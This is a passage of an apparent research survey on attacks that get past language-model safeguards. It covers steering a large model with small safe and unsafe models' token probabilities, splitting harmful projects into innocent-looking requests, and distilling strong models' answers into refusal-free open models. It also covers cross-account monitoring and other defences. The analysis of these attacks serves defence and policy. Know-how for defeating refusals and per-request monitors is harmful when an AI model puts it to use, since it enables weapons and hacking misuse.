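In *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, Lu, Guo and Kong (2026) explain why multiplying probabilities should work and propose an alternative. They treat each model's output as a forecast of what the large model would have written before its safety training. The small unsafe model gives a rough but fairly unbiased forecast. The large model's forecast is better informed, but safety training has distorted it. The small safe model provides an estimate of that distortion, which the attacker can reverse.

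The best way to combine the forecasts depends on how one scores errors. If the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, as in ordinary language-model training, the best rule is Zhao and colleagues' formula with α = 1. If the score uses squared errors, the best rule adds the difference between the small models:

*P*<sub>new</sub> = *P*<sub>strong</sub> + *P*<sub>weak unsafe</sub> − *P*<sub>weak safe</sub>

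The attacker then adjusts the result so that the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. In the example above, the compliance probability becomes 0.05 + 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.85.

The multiplication rule can greatly exaggerate noise in tiny probabilities. If one small model gives an irrelevant token a chance of one in a million and the other gives it one in 10,000, the formula makes that token 100 times as likely before normalization. The addition rule avoids this but can react too weakly to useful differences. Lu and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that multiplies when lowering a token's probability and adds when raising it. In the example, multiplication lowers the probability of refusal to about 0.11, leaving 0.89 for compliance.

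The hybrid made the most difference on gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment. The two helpers were the smaller gpt-oss-20b and a version of it without refusals. The hybrid succeeded about as often as the unsafe helper did alone, while every other combination rule stayed below 30%. The optimality proofs assume that the small models' forecasts are unbiased, which is only approximately true. The proof for the hybrid also covers just two possible tokens, so the evidence for its advantage with a full vocabulary is experimental.

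Lu and colleagues also tested whether the attack recovers the large model's abilities. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to refuse math problems, whose answers are easy to check, unlike instructions for a weapon. On problems of medium difficulty, the steered model answered 55% correctly, compared with 37% for the 8-billion-parameter helper and 52% for the large model without the refusal training. The attacker therefore got the large model's skill and not just the helper's.

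### Access and cost

To combine the probabilities, an attacker must see the target's probability for every possible next token, and must also choose the token themselves and make the target continue from it. Someone who runs a downloaded model can do both, but a commercial API usually returns a partial list of probabilities at best.

A list of the target's most likely next tokens might be enough for the attack, because Zhao and colleagues found that the tokens an unsafe model prefers are mostly among the safe model's ten most likely. But the attacker would also need to be able to prefill the target's response, and would have to send a new request for each token. The provider's classifiers could still block the answer. The small models also have to divide text into the same tokens as the target, or the attacker has to match up the two vocabularies. Zhao and colleagues think the attack could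 work on closed models but didn't test it on any.

Attacks that combine a small model's probabilities with the target's mainly concern open-weight models, whose refusals an attacker can also remove by fine-tuning. The main advantage of combining probabilities is that the attacker trains only the small model, and fine-tuning 7 billion parameters takes far less computing power than fine-tuning 70 billion. On Llama 2 13B, the combined attack also succeeded slightly more often (99.4%) than fine-tuning the target itself (93.7%).

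An attacker who combines the models' probabilities has to run the small models for every token. Two 7-billion-parameter models add about 20% to the computation for a 70-billion-parameter target, and two 1.3-billion-parameter models add about 4%. Fine-tuning takes more computation at first, but the altered model then takes no more to run than the original. Removing the refusal direction requires neither training nor extra computation for each answer. Combining probabilities is most useful for a very large open model that the attacker lacks the resources to fine-tune and that nobody has released without its refusals.

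## Splitting a harmful task between a safeguarded model and an unsafeguarded one

Most of the attacks described so far get the strong model to write something its developer wanted it to refuse. An attacker can also get useful help from a strong model without doing this. Suppose a harmful project has ten steps. Nine are difficult but common engineering tasks, and one is easy but openly harmful. A safeguarded model refuses the project as a whole. An open-weight model with its refusals removed attempts every step but fails on the difficult ones. The attacker therefore sends the nine ordinary steps to the safeguarded model as separate requests, then has the unsafeguarded model do the tenth and combine the results.

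### The 2024 experiments

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested two ways of dividing the work. In manual decomposition, a person decided how to split the task. For example, to produce a program with a deliberate security flaw, the strong model wrote a secure program and the weak model added the flaw. In automated decomposition, the weak model proposed three harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples when it attempted the original task.

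| Task | Weak and strong model | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a planted flaw | Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Programs with a planted flaw | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Programs with a planted flaw | Llama 2 13B, Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
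| Nude images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 2.0% | 0% | 30.0% |

For the programs and scripts, the team also had each model do both halves of the task alone, and the table gives the better of its two results. The gain therefore comes from combining different models and not just from dividing the task. A fourth experiment tested tweets meant to turn particular users against a politician. The combination again did better than either model alone, but GPT-4 simulated the users. GPT-4 also graded the programs and scripts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

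### Tests on newer models

Splitting a task is only worthwhile if the strong model would refuse the whole task and the weak model can't do it alone. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, note that newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't refuse the example tasks from 2024. They therefore collected 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained Claude models refused and two weak open models usually got wrong, but on which several strong models agreed when they did answer. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, split each question into harmless-looking ones for the strong model and worked out the final answer from the replies.

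| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best jailbreak tested | Correct with split questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting had the largest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, which refused the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered most of the questions without any attack, and jailbreaks worked better on it than splitting. Splitting harmless questions that the strong model would have answered anyway lowered accuracy, so the gain comes from avoiding refusals, not from extra computation.

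The 50.6% for GPT-5 overstates what the attacker gained. If the questions have four options, like the set they were based on, guessing gets about 25% right, and GPT-5's 1.3% is lower only because refusals count as wrong answers. The team also chose questions that weak models got wrong, which makes the strong model's contribution look as large as possible. On a similar set of cybersecurity questions, splitting helped less, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them.

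Longer tasks give better evidence than multiple-choice questions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) reports that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, working alone, solved none of a set of hard hacking exercises. It solved 37% to 40% when it directed several copies of GPT-5.2, each given only a narrow piece of the work that looked like ordinary engineering.

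Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, on 253 harmful office and software tasks such as falsifying records. When given whole tasks, six of the seven models refused 88% to 96% and completed at most 2.8%. When each task was split into about six steps and the model's memory was cleared between steps, these six models refused 6% to 17% and completed 43% to 68%. A small Llama model with its refusals removed attempted every task whole but completed none.

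However, the same strong model carried out all the steps in this test, and GPT-4o split the task, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could do with a weak model as planner. Some steps also concealed a harmful instruction instead of leaving it out, which is closer to an ordinary jailbreak.

### Training an open model on harmless answers

An attacker can also use the strong model's answers as training data. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) collected a strong model's answers to about 5,000 harmless questions in a field close to a dangerous one. They used these answers to fine-tune open models whose refusals had been removed, then tested the models on eight tasks about chemical weapons. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, whose models supplied most of the answers.

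They measured how much of the difference between the open model and the strong one the training removed:

gap recovered = (score after training − score before) / (strong model's score − score before)

If an open model scored 2 before training and 3 after, and the strong model scored 4, the training would have recovered half the gap. In the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B recovered 24.7%. Training on textbooks or on the open model's own answers helped little or made results worse, so the strong model's answers gave the attacker something they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

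Newer source models gave better results. Trained on answers from Claude 4 Opus, the same Llama model recovered 71.1% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it presumably remained further behind Claude 4 Opus itself. The subject of the training data also mattered. In a comparison of several fields, training on answers from the closest harmless field recovered 33.7% of the gap, while training on answers about biology recovered 16.9%. A model that had only copied the strong model's style should have improved about equally in both cases.

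The scores come from a language model that compared written instructions, and nobody tested whether the instructions would work. This grader agreed with human experts on 88% of pairs of answers, but it lowered the score for only about half of the mistakes the team planted. In this subject, one wrong detail can make a procedure useless, so a model that recovers 39% of the gap may still write instructions that are far from usable.

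Ordinary safeguards reduced the effect without preventing it. Training on openly harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for the closest harmless ones. The team also tried an early version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which refused 99.92% of the original harmless questions, a rate that would make a model nearly useless to anyone who works in the field. But the team found other harmless questions that the guarded system answered, and training on those answers recovered 49.0% of the gap, about as much as training on an unguarded model's answers.

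Once training is finished, the attacker no longer needs the strong model. The provider can notice the attack only while the attacker is collecting answers, and banning the account afterwards does not stop the attack.

### The strong model's contribution

Jones and colleagues describe their method as misuse without jailbreaking, because the strong model does exactly what its developer intended. Refusal training and classifiers that check one request at a time are meant to prevent harmful answers, but an attacker who splits a task well never asks the strong model for one. The attack defeats only a safeguard meant to recognize a harmful project spread over many requests, if the provider has one. A model could therefore resist every known jailbreak and still help this attacker.

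The boundary is less clear in practice. GPT-5 answered only 48% of the split-up biology questions, so many of them evidently still looked suspicious.

The strong model's contribution also varies widely. Claude 3 Opus raised Llama 2 70B's success rate on flawed programs by 39 percentage points but Mixtral 8x7B's by only 6, from 25.3% to 31.3%. Mixtral could already do some of these tasks alone, and it used Opus's output poorly.

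Sometimes the weak model can't use the help. Llama 2 13B reached only 4% with the same assistance, compared with 10% for the smaller Llama 2 7B, so size can't be the only reason. The 13B model may have refused some of the work. A weak model also has to know which questions to ask and notice when an answer doesn't fit the rest of the project. Splitting the task fails when the hardest step is plainly harmful, because the strong model refuses that step and the weak one can't do it.

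### Monitoring across requests and accounts

Attackers have already used this approach. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 targets by splitting the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

A provider can automatically review each account's requests together. Brown and colleagues (2025) kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a language model judge them as a group. They measured detection by the probability that this monitor rates a random malicious user as more suspicious than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probability rose from 0.71 with single requests to 0.86 with the user's history. The monitor became much less precise when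 malicious users also sent many harmless requests, and the method relies on each attacker using only one account.

The monitor that Brown and colleagues introduced in 2026 also works across accounts by grouping similar requests from different users. When a group accumulates enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly blocked something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor with the same false alarm rate caught 55%. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than usual. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variations of the same prompt under different accounts.

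A false-alarm rate of 1.47% is too high for a large service because it would disrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse about 0.05% of traffic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends comparing monitors at a fixed false-alarm rate because a provider can block or review only a small fraction of harmless use. The monitor's advantage also shrank as harmless traffic grew, and real services probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

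Better monitoring also has limits. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that when a service can't link an attacker's requests to one person, none of the ten policies they tested both stopped the attacks and kept false blocks low.

Stronger identity checks would help link requests, but they make a service harder to join and require users to give up some privacy. Comparing conversations across accounts also reduces privacy, because the provider has to store some record of what users write, which some business customers don't allow. A chemistry teacher and a weapon maker may ask the same questions, so a monitor that relies on subject matter will sometimes flag the teacher.

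### Limits on bulk use and sharing between providers

Providers also look for people who collect answers in bulk, mainly to stop competitors from copying their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Individual requests often looked harmless, but thousands of nearly identical ones across coordinated accounts revealed the pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the company disrupted a similar campaign to copy hidden reasoning.

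Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that, by October, new methods had cut the data such campaigns collected by 90% to 99%.

These defenses may do little against someone who wants to train an open model on one dangerous subject. The three companies averaged roughly 670 exchanges per account, so eight accounts at that rate could collect the 5,000 answers that Kaunismaa and colleagues used. A limit low enough to stop this would also stop many ordinary businesses, which send thousands of requests a day. Kaunismaa's team suggests vetting customers before giving them access to advanced scientific help. This wouldn't affect most users, but it would burden students and independent researchers, who may have no institution to vouch for them.

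An attacker can also divide the requests among several companies, so that each sees only part of the project. In a 2026 advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warn that the Chinese companies they accuse of copying American models already spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect such copying.

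Providers could use the same channel to share information about misuse, but copying campaigns are easier to describe to a competitor. They leave technical traces, such as shared payment methods and network addresses, that a provider can pass on without revealing what anyone wrote. Two companies might have to compare users' requests to recognize a weapons project split between their models. If companies share this information, a customer whom one of them wrongly flags could lose access to several services.

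### The least guarded capable model

Most attackers would find it simpler to give the whole task to the least guarded model that can do it. That could be one of the two leading models that FAR.AI broke for less than $300 each, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, or a capable open model they download after someone else has stripped it of its refusals. They then don't have to plan the split, check each answer or fit the pieces together.

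Splitting a task is therefore worth the effort mainly when a well-guarded model is much better at it than any less guarded one. This is most likely just after a company releases a much stronger closed model. AISI estimates that open models take 4 to 7 months to catch up, which suggests how long the advantage might last, although each new closed model can also supply better training data for open ones.
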